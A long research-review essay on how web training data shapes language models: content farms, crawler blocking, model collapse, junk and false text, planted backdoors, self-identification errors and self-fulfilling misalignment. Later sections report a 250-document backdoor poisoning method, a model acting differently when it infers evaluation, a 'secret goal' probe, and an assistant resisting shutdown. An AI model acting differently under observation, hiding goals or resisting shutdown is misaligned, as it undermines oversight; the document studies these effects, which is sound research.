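Two studies come closer to testing whether a model uses a document's source to decide which claims to accept. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with or without labels giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They included a location with every question and checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer for each of two countries. At 3 billion parameters, this happened for 24.1 percent of pairs with models trained on the labels and 21.4 percent with models trained without them. The gain is small, but it shows that labels in training can help a model choose between competing facts.

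Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They further trained a pretrained model of 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers in separate question-and-answer examples, while statements with the other tag never did.

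The researchers next trained the model on new statements, each with one of the two tags, without any examples to confirm them. When it later answered questions, the model relied more on the new statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, and it was larger in bigger models. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, however, the model did better on statements with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

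In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if its statements helped the model predict other documents. This measure works when most of those documents are accurate. If hundreds of content farms repeat the same forecast about AI, each farm's pages help predict the others', and a model might learn to rely on the farms. A careful blog that disagreed with them could look unreliable.

### When good sources block crawlers

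Labels can't help with pages that never enter the corpus. Many publishers now use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their site. Crawlers can ignore these requests, but Common Crawl respects them.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of web sources for AI training, found that in less than a year robots.txt files had restricted about 5 percent of the tokens in C4 and other major corpora. Sites' terms of service restricted nearly 45 percent. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4 closed completely to crawlers between 2023 and 2024. The difference between 5 and 28 percent suggests that the best sources restricted crawlers first.

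Blocking has since spread. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to Zhang and colleagues. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the sites behind a large collection of images and captions from Common Crawl. It found 353,000 robots.txt files with a rule naming Common Crawl's own crawler. The owners had probably added the rule after the crawler saved their pages.

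The archive therefore keeps a newspaper's old articles but stops receiving new ones. *Consent in Crisis* warns that this shifts training data away from news and forums and towards older text. The loss matters particularly for AI as a topic, because a reliable article from 2021 contains little information about the systems of 2026.

Content farms that depend on search traffic have less reason to block crawlers. Suppose careful publishers supply 20 of every 100 pages about AI, and half of those 20 become unavailable while the other pages remain. The careful share falls from 20 to 11 percent, even though nobody has written anything worse. A farm may also reword a blocked article and publish it. The corpus would then contain the newspaper's reporting, possibly with new errors, and the source label would name the farm.

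## Effects on what models know

Bad pages that get past the filters could make a model lose uncommon facts, because machine-written text mostly repeats common ones. They could also make it reason less carefully or learn false claims. Researchers have tested these harms separately, often with small models or with far more bad text than a web crawl contains.

### How rare facts disappear

Model collapse is the decline in models when each new one trains on text generated by earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes three kinds of error that build up over generations. A model trains on only a limited sample of text, its design may be too simple to represent that text fully, and training may not find the best version of the model.

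The limited sample alone can make rare facts disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions that OssaNet, the invented fracture detector from the earlier interview, performs poorly on wrists. A model learns this proportion perfectly and generates 1,000 new documents. The next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions this fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If that happens, no later model can recover it.

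A fact that survives the first generation can still disappear in a later one. If q is the chance that a single mention has died out after some number of generations, the chance after one more is about e^(q−1). For a fact with ten mentions, the chance of losing all of them is q¹⁰.

| Documents that mention the fact, out of 1,000 | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
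| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained indiscriminately on model output lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rarest content. Language models can remain fluent while they lose facts, according to *SynthSentry* (2026), so a developer who checked only whether the output read well could miss the damage.

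### Does keeping human text prevent collapse?

In the example, each generation's text replaces everything before it, but old web pages usually stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models don't collapse if synthetic text accumulates alongside the real text.

Suppose instead that each model mentions the wrist problem only half as often as its training data does. If each generation trains only on the previous model's output, the share of documents with the fact falls from one in 1,000 to about one in a million after ten generations. If each generation trains on the original 1,000 documents plus 1,000 from every earlier model, the share falls only to about one in 3,000, and the original mention stays in the corpus.

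Researchers disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), a study of image generators, cites work in which the test error levelled off as data accumulated. It also cites a result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. Part of the dispute may be about what counts as collapse. In the example, the fact is still becoming rarer after ten rounds, but the decline is much slower, and a developer might reasonably accept it.

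Recent experiments try to imitate the web more closely. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), the training set gains new human and synthetic text with each generation, but the human share shrinks. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) notes that in later studies, collapse depended on how the synthetic data was generated and how much human data remained.

People also select and edit much of the machine-written text they publish. *Technohybridism* contrasts this with the closed loop in model-collapse experiments, where a model's output goes straight into the next model's training data. A content farm that uses a script to publish articles no one has read beforehand is closer to that loop.

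It is hard to tell from the web alone whether collapse has begun. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, tried to forecast it by measuring how similar English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl were to one another from 2013 to 2025. Similarity rose steadily, but starting before the public used large language models. They suggest older translation software caused the early increase. They didn't train any models on the articles, so the trend doesn't show that newer data makes models worse.

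### Tests on recent crawls

The developers of FineWeb came closer to a direct test in 2024. They trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using 27 billion tokens per model. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web article about the corpus, some crawls produced much better models than others, and the last few did well.

The developers wondered whether synthetic text explained the good results. They had no reliable way to detect it, so they counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The phrases stayed about equally common until a crawl in spring 2023, then became much more common. The developers concluded that synthetic text did not seem to harm the models drastically, though they could not say that it had improved them. They left open whether this would hold for much larger training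 runs.

Crawls differ in many ways besides their share of synthetic text, and the developers could not explain why some performed so much worse than others. The share of pages containing AI text has also grown since then, from about 7 percent in early 2024 to 24 percent in August 2026, by Visokay and colleagues' estimates. The check is good evidence against a sudden collapse at the lower level, but weaker evidence about today's crawls.

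### When synthetic text helps

Developers often generate training text on purpose, and it can improve a model. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in various formats. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, half rewritten text and half ordinary web text that a classifier had rated highly for educational value.

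| Training data | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The highly rated web text alone | 11.82 |
| DCLM web text alone | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia's style | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers, using an earlier team's prompt | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical problems | 15.31 |

Rewriting in Wikipedia's style gave better results than the highly rated web text alone, but it did not match DCLM, the best web corpus tested. Of eight rewriting prompts from earlier work, only the question-and-answer one clearly beat DCLM. A larger rewriting model didn't help. With the mathematical format, one with 27 billion parameters led to a score of 14.76, slightly lower than with the smaller model.

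These gains don't show that content-farm articles are good for models. Niklaus and colleagues chose the source pages and formats, rewrote each page only once and kept ordinary web text in the mix, whereas a content farm's script selects stories for their traffic. The benchmarks also test reading, reasoning and mathematics, so scores could rise even if a model lost its knowledge of the one report that OssaNet performs poorly on wrists.

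### Training on viral posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on junk text and reasoning, in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways.

Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the second, a language model labelled posts as junk for content such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated or unsupported claims, clickbait or spam. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 76 percent of the time.

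For each definition, the researchers trained four existing chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1.22 million tokens of junk, control posts or a mixture. They then gave every model the same short instruction training. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3 8B. In the science test, the model answers school questions step by step. The long-text test measures how well it finds and combines information in long documents.

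| Junk share of the posts | Science, engagement junk | Long text, engagement junk | Science, content junk | Long text, content junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

The fair comparison for models trained on junk is with models trained only on control posts, because even control posts lowered some scores. Before training on any posts, the model scored 77.2 on the science test and 93.9 on the long-text test.

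Engagement junk lowered the science score by 15 points when it made up all of the posts, but by about one point at 20 percent. Content junk is closer to low-quality AI speculation, since its definition includes exaggerated and unsupported claims. It had almost no effect on either test at 80 percent, and did harm only when the model trained on nothing else.

Engagement junk mainly damaged the model's reasoning. In an analysis of 501 wrong answers, 86.6 percent had missing or incomplete reasoning, and most of those had none at all. Only 11.8 percent were classed as factual errors. Short posts explain part of the damage. The junk model scored 10.0 points below the control model on the science test when the researchers selected posts by length alone, and 16.6 points below when they selected by popularity alone. They cannot fully explain why popularity matters so much.

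Further training repaired only part of the damage. The researchers trained the damaged model on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, but its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. Some of that gap comes from training on posts of any kind, since the control model also scored about 5 points below the original.

The experiment does not closely resemble pretraining. The junk amounted to about one five-millionth of the tokens in Olmo 3's training mix, but the models trained on it in a single block at the end and went through it three times. When the researchers made each update to the model ten times smaller, the gap between the junk and control models on long text shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. A model trained on the same posts scattered among trillions of other tokens might show no measurable loss.

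Viral posts also have little in common with most content-farm pages. The 2023 radiologist article is nine hundred words long and probably had few readers, so the engagement measure would place it closer to the control posts than to the junk. The results are therefore better evidence about scraping social media than about machine-written articles or long video transcripts.

### Contradictory claims in the training data

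Pretraining data often contains both true and false answers to the same question, and models tend to favour the true ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested when this happens by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This can be misleading. Suppose half of the answers to a question are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that simply copied these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each error 5 percent. It would seem to prefer the truth by ten to one. Krestnikov instead calculated

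share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total probability of all possible wrong answers)

A model that copies the frequencies scores exactly 50 percent, however many kinds of error there are.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 59.0 percent, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model learned the false system about as well as the true one, giving the correct answer a share of 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when both answers had the same length.

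A different false rule, which corrupted only one step of each solution, lost out slightly, and Krestnikov can't say which features of a rule decide the outcome. The experiments mainly concern arithmetic and algebra, so they may not predict how models learn facts from ordinary prose. If they do, scattered mistakes would be less dangerous than one repeated mistake. Speech recognisers that misheard "OssaNet" in different ways would produce scattered mistakes, while a content farm that reworded one forecast six times would produce six pages that make the same prediction.

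Models may also be able to use other claims on a page as a clue to whether a claim is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned really happened. The annotators marked 2.09 percent of the mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were spread at random. A model could therefore learn that one false statement makes other false statements nearby more likely. The evidence is indirect, because an accurate article can mention an event to report that it did not happen.

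More training doesn't necessarily make a model better at telling what is true from what only sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between favoring what was true and what sounded true.

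### How repetition changes answers

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether repeating false claims can replace facts a model already knows. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. Each fact had a correct version (the cheetah is the fastest animal) and a plausible false one (the tiger is the fastest animal). The researchers wrote both versions in many styles, including news reports, encyclopaedia entries and forum posts, and varied the share of text that contained the false version.

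When 10 percent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent false text, they gave it 27 to 33 percent of the time. The rate passed 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of the text was false, although the paper's abstract gives that result for any share of false text from 50 percent up. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from one definite answer to another instead of becoming less certain. These switches tended to be sudden.

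These results suggest that a false claim has to outnumber the true one by a wide margin to win most of the time. That is reassuring for settled facts, since more pages usually get them right than wrong. But the training text contained only statements about these 52 facts. In a real corpus, the repeated claim would be mixed with other text, and the model would see it much less often.

The bushfire experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real misinformation in a smaller dose. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences, and had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

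The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text. In one version of the text, 100 passages with the misleading claim made up 1.76 percent of the tokens. Of two other versions, one replaced those passages with corrected passages and the other with unrelated ones. The researchers trained three models on each version and asked each model for 12 pieces of writing, such as summaries and public briefings. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson.

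| Passages in the training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Misleading | 15 |
| Corrected | 3 |
| Unrelated | 1 |

Public briefings were worst affected, and seven of the nine contained the claim. Models often repeated the story of the arrests without the false number, so a test that asked only how many people the police had arrested could miss that a model had learned the misleading story.

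Tian and Rizoiu also tested how far training on a false fact affects a model's answers to other questions. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In a guessing game, a simple program then had to pick a country's capital from eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities.

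The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Part of the difference comes from the game, which can correct a single wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for models trained on the truth. It had learned to complete a sentence with the wrong city, but it did not consistently answer questions as if that city were the capital.

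Standard benchmarks would barely have revealed the problem. In one comparison, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU than the original model. A model trained on true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, so nearly all of the loss came from the extra training itself rather than from the false statements.

### What 250 planted documents show

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each malicious document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without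 it.

The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion. The number of documents mattered more than their share of the data, so a larger corpus gave no extra protection.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 content-farm articles are enough to make a model believe a false forecast. Its trigger appeared only in the planted documents, so nothing else in the corpus contradicted the link between the trigger and gibberish. A forecast that no hospital will employ radiologists, by contrast, competes with every page that mentions a radiologist at work. The models that Churina and colleagues tested gave the false answer no more than a third of the time when true and false versions were equally common.

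The result is more relevant to subjects that few people write about. Suppose a content farm publishes 250 pages claiming that a new, obscure AI product has an ability it lacks, and nobody else writes about the product. As with the trigger phrase, nothing else in the training data would counteract the false claim. It is unknown whether a model would learn such a claim as readily as it learned to produce gibberish.

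Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the full post-training of a commercial assistant.

### What models know about AI

These experiments covered subjects such as school science, capitals, bushfires and algebra, and none asked models about AI. They therefore don't show whether content farms or video transcripts cause models' mistakes about AI, or how often models are wrong about release dates or their own abilities. The case that careless speculation about AI damages what models know about AI is based on results from other subjects.

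Even accurate pages about AI can mislead a model once they are out of date. Suppose that over two years, 1,000 pages correctly describe one system as the most capable available. A better system then appears, and 50 pages describe it that way before the crawl ends. A model that copied these frequencies would name the older system about 95 percent of the time. Filtering out low-quality pages wouldn't correct this error, because the older pages were accurate when they were written. Showing the model each page's date might help.

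A corpus can also contain a forecast without its outcome. Olmo 3's crawls stop at the end of 2024, so they can include the radiologist article but no page that reports whether its prediction came true. If someone asks about it in 2026, the model may restate the forecast as fact. Careful forecasts cause the same problem, though their authors are more likely to state the date and the uncertainty in the text.

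A model's own abilities are harder for it to learn about, because most pages that describe a model appear after its release, when its pretraining corpus is already complete. The corpus instead describes earlier systems, including many tasks they could not do. A model that relied on those pages could underestimate its abilities, while one that relied on sales pages could overestimate them. Developers can add correct information during post-training, but they would have to know which mistakes to look for.

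Web search can supply newer facts, but it may also return a content farm's article alongside a hospital's staffing report. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information attributed to different invented sources and found that the models ranked types of source in a highly consistent order of credibility. The conflicts were in the prompt, so the study doesn't show how models weigh sources during training.

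The design of the bushfire experiment would suit a direct test. Researchers could continue training copies of one model, each on farm articles about radiologists, corrected versions of those articles, or unrelated text of the same length. They could then ask each copy whether hospitals employed radiologists at the end of 2025 and what advice it would give a student considering radiology. The advice would matter as much as the direct answer, because the bushfire models often repeated a misleading story after they stopped reproducing its central number. A second set of texts, taken from transcripts of videos that make the same prediction, would show whether the format makes a difference.

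## Effects on how models see themselves and behave

Text about AI can also affect how a model sees itself, and the easiest part of this to test is what the model calls itself. In December 2024, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer sampled eight answers from DeepSeek-V3 about its identity, and it called itself ChatGPT in five of them, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*.

### How often models give the wrong name

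The largest survey, *who do llms self identify as* (2026), asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages and collected five answers to each question in each language. Across all the models, about 8 percent of answers gave the wrong name, and the median model's rate was below 1 percent. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but that figure overstates how common the problem is because each model gave 320 answers. A model that erred once in 320 answers on average would have a 63 percent chance of at least one error.

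Most of the wrong answers named ChatGPT or Claude. Errors were rarest in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 erred only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often erred in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Developers may have taught these models their names mainly in the languages they expected their customers to use.

In a smaller survey from March 2026, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 36 or 38 of 102 models (the article gives both figures) claimed to be another model at least once. The rate was 77 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and zero for most models.

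Reasoning before answering may help models identify themselves correctly. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, while the non-reasoning models did not appear to clearly recognize their own identity. But DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale also reasons before answering, and it sometimes begins its reasoning by assuming it is ChatGPT.

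Indirect questions can produce far more errors. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid questions about a model's name, developer and home country inside stories, puzzles and pictures. If the model evaded the question, another model asked up to three follow-ups, each more direct than the last. The share of conversations in which a model made a direct false claim about itself ranged from 0 to 82 percent across 16 models. These prompts encourage the model to deduce an answer, so some errors may be guesses it would not have made if asked plainly.

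The rates also fell between versions. Qwen3.5-Plus made false claims in 74 percent of conversations and Qwen3.6-Plus in 14 percent, while Kimi's rate fell from 61 percent in K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened their identity training, though this is unconfirmed.

### Web pages or another model's answers

A model can learn the wrong name for itself from ordinary web pages, because people post ChatGPT conversations online and content farms sometimes leave chatbot messages in their articles. It can also learn the wrong name through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers.

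Companies disagree about which of these happened. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its crawled pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that it added none intentionally. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

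A model giving the wrong name can't settle such a dispute, because both routes can put the same sentence, "I am ChatGPT", into the training data. Suppose 60 percent of distilled models give another company's name at least once, and 40 percent of other models do so because of web pages. If 30 percent of all models are distilled, a model that gives a wrong name has only a 39 percent chance of being distilled, up from 30 percent.

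Some errors are hard to explain by distillation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. Chinese web pages about those chatbots are a simpler explanation than Anthropic training it on answers from both. A reader commented on the March survey that some models trained on text from before 2022 claim to be Siri or Alexa. These models seem to adopt the name of whichever assistant their training data mentions most.

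Models also overestimate how much text GPT and Claude models write. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to identify which model had written each text, and 97.7 percent of their answers named a model from one of these two families. A model that associates AI writing with those families might associate its own answers with them too.

Consistently giving the same wrong name is better evidence of distillation than giving it once. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 misidentified themselves, they said they were Claude about 95 to 100 percent of the time, whereas Perceptron Mk1 gave more than a dozen wrong names. But the instruction-trained OLMo models consistently call themselves ChatGPT, and the Allen Institute publishes their training data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples include 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The name could therefore have come from these conversations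 as well as from web pages.

Researchers have proposed two tests for the cause, but neither can distinguish between the two routes. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats wrong identity claims as a measure of distillation and finds more of them in base models than in fine-tuned ones. But a base model has not yet been trained to give its own name, so it should make more errors however the wrong name entered its data.

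*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves. Their outputs differed enough to show that they were not rebranded copies of the models they named. The researchers concluded that the models had hallucinated their identities, but a model trained partly on another's answers could also produce quite different text.

A developer with an open corpus could test the web explanation directly by training two copies of a model, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the pages in which a chatbot names itself.

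### How a description could become behaviour

If a model gives the wrong name for itself, the developer can fairly easily train it to give the right one. The model's assumptions about how AIs behave are harder to correct, because the developer may not know which situations will reveal them.

Models can learn to act on descriptions in their training data even when those descriptions are not in the prompt, which is called out-of-context learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never trained it on examples of Pangolin doing so.

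In a later experiment with a subtler habit, researchers trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added those notes when it had been told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain such results with the persona selection model. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In simplified form, the probability that the Assistant takes some action is

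P(action) = Σ_c P(action | character c) × P(c | training)

Suppose a base model has only two possible personas, a treacherous machine that misbehaves 90 percent of the time and a helpful assistant that misbehaves 5 percent of the time. If pretraining gives the treacherous machine a probability of 30 percent, the model misbehaves 30.5 percent of the time. If pretraining gives it a probability of 10 percent, the model misbehaves 13.5 percent of the time.

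If post-training then supplies evidence that favours the helpful assistant by 20 to 1, the two rates fall to 6.8 and 5.5 percent, and most of the difference from pretraining disappears. The effect of pretraining text about AI therefore depends partly on how strong the post-training is and on whether it covers the situations in which the model later acts.

Several observations fit this account. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed wishes to harm people, as if the training had selected a malicious character. The effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code, because obeying such a request doesn't imply malice.

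In another test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal from a well-known thought experiment about dangerous AI. They think post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal, so it probably came from text about AI. Because the prompt had already told the model that it had a secret goal, the answer shows that the model had learned the stereotype, but not that it pursued paperclips in ordinary use.

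An older study linked a similar answer to fiction. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much individual training passages affected the probability of particular answers, including one from an assistant that did not want its developers to shut it down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the passages that most influenced this answer included science fiction about an AI that wanted to survive. For a much smaller model, the influential passages mostly just shared words with the answer. Influence functions only approximate a passage's effect, and the researchers did not retrain the model without the fiction.

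Under this model, a careless video transcript and a careful research paper could both make a treacherous character more probable if they describe one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully the model explains assistants' behavior, and they leave open whether the underlying system has goals apart from the character it imitates.

### Training models with different accounts of AI

Tice and colleagues (ICML 2026) changed the text about AI in models' training data to test for self-fulfilling misalignment, in which depictions of misbehaving AIs make a model misbehave more. The term comes from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

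Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The main versions differed in what the data contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary data.
- The filtered model trained without the 9.30 percent of pretraining data that the researchers' AI blocklist flagged, or the 7.88 percent of midtraining data. The researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
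- Two more models trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs either behaved badly or behaved well.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI can design its successor to follow its developers' goals or its own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles, podcast transcripts and other writing about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook. For each question in the first group, they generated roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI made the good choice in a similar situation, and about as many in which it made the bad one. The documents included news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots. The researchers generated none for the textbook questions, to test whether the effects carried over to questions the documents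 didn't cover.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. In the late versions, the researchers added the synthetic documents only during midtraining or in a final phase of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. For the last column, they gave every model the same post-training and instructed it to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
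|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discourse removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned AIs added in the final phase | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned AIs added in the final phase | 1% | 1% | 9% |

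Removing AI discourse made the base model choose worse actions less often. The rate fell by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary web text about AI can make a base model's choices worse.

Adding bad examples had a less consistent effect. Spread over all of training, they raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. Documents about aligned AIs lowered both rates by more than 30 points. The drop on the textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorised an answer for each situation. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the two tests were still quite similar.

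The 45 percent rate without filtering is also close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model could get such a score by often choosing the first option, regardless of its content. Tice and colleagues reduced this problem by asking every question with the options in both orders. Their base models chose the first option 40 to 60 percent of the time on most prompts.

A simple calculation suggests that a bias of this size can't explain the whole gap. Suppose a model automatically picks the first option on 20 percent of questions and answers the rest on their content. It would choose the first option 60 percent of the time. If 31 percent of its content-based answers were misaligned, its measured rate would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.31, or about 35 percent, well below 45. But the unfiltered model had the strongest bias of the models compared, so part of its higher rate may come from the order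 of the options.

### What remained after post-training

Post-training reduced the advantage of filtering from 14 points to 6 on the article questions. With the shorter instruction "You are an AI assistant", the advantage was 10 points. The models trained on text about aligned AIs kept a larger advantage over the unfiltered model, although the data added late lost part of its effect.

Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout training chose the misaligned option less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did, at 21 percent compared with 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Adding the documents late had the opposite effect, even though it used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so timing seems to have mattered more than quantity.

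Post-training may matter more than either. The researchers gave the same questions and instruction to OLMo 2, which was also trained on DCLM's pages but went through more extensive post-training at the Allen Institute. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the misaligned option 8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the best of the table's models trained with added aligned documents. This shows that a model can score well on this test without special documents about aligned AIs, but the models differ in many ways, so it doesn't show that post-training made the difference.

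The effects of pretraining lasted when the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice examples, with misalignment rates staying about the same. But all of the main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Even a model trained on text about aligned AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked how it would rule the world.

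### Costs and limits of the experiment

The synthetic documents slightly reduced the models' general ability. Averaged over seven tests, the unfiltered model scored 49 percent, the filtered model 48 percent, and the model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout training 45 percent. Adding such documents late in training gave an average of 47 percent.

Scores on some individual tests changed more than the averages. Adding documents about aligned AIs throughout training lowered the score on easy science questions from 85 to 74 percent and on a test of physical common sense from 66 to 55 percent. The average score also fell to 46 percent for a model given documents about misaligned AIs for just as long, which suggests that the drop came from adding so much synthetic text rather than from its content. The researchers also note that the added data changed the order of the other documents,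 which can affect scores by itself.

The researchers trained each version of the model only once, because a full run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the error bars show only how much the results varied across eight ways of asking the questions. A second model trained on the same unfiltered data might have scored somewhat differently.

The test also measures only models' answers to written questions, each of which describes a situation clearly and offers two actions, one plainly worse than the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1 percent of the time when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when asked to imitate a misaligned AI. So the test shows whether a model picks an obviously good action over an obviously bad one, but not what it would do during a long task with tools. The 6.9-billion-parameter models weren't capable enough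 to be tested on such tasks.

Broader personality tests gave mixed results. The filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it may have learned too little about how an AI should behave, which would have moved its answers closer to chance. Removing text about AI may therefore remove useful expectations about assistants along with the harmful ones.

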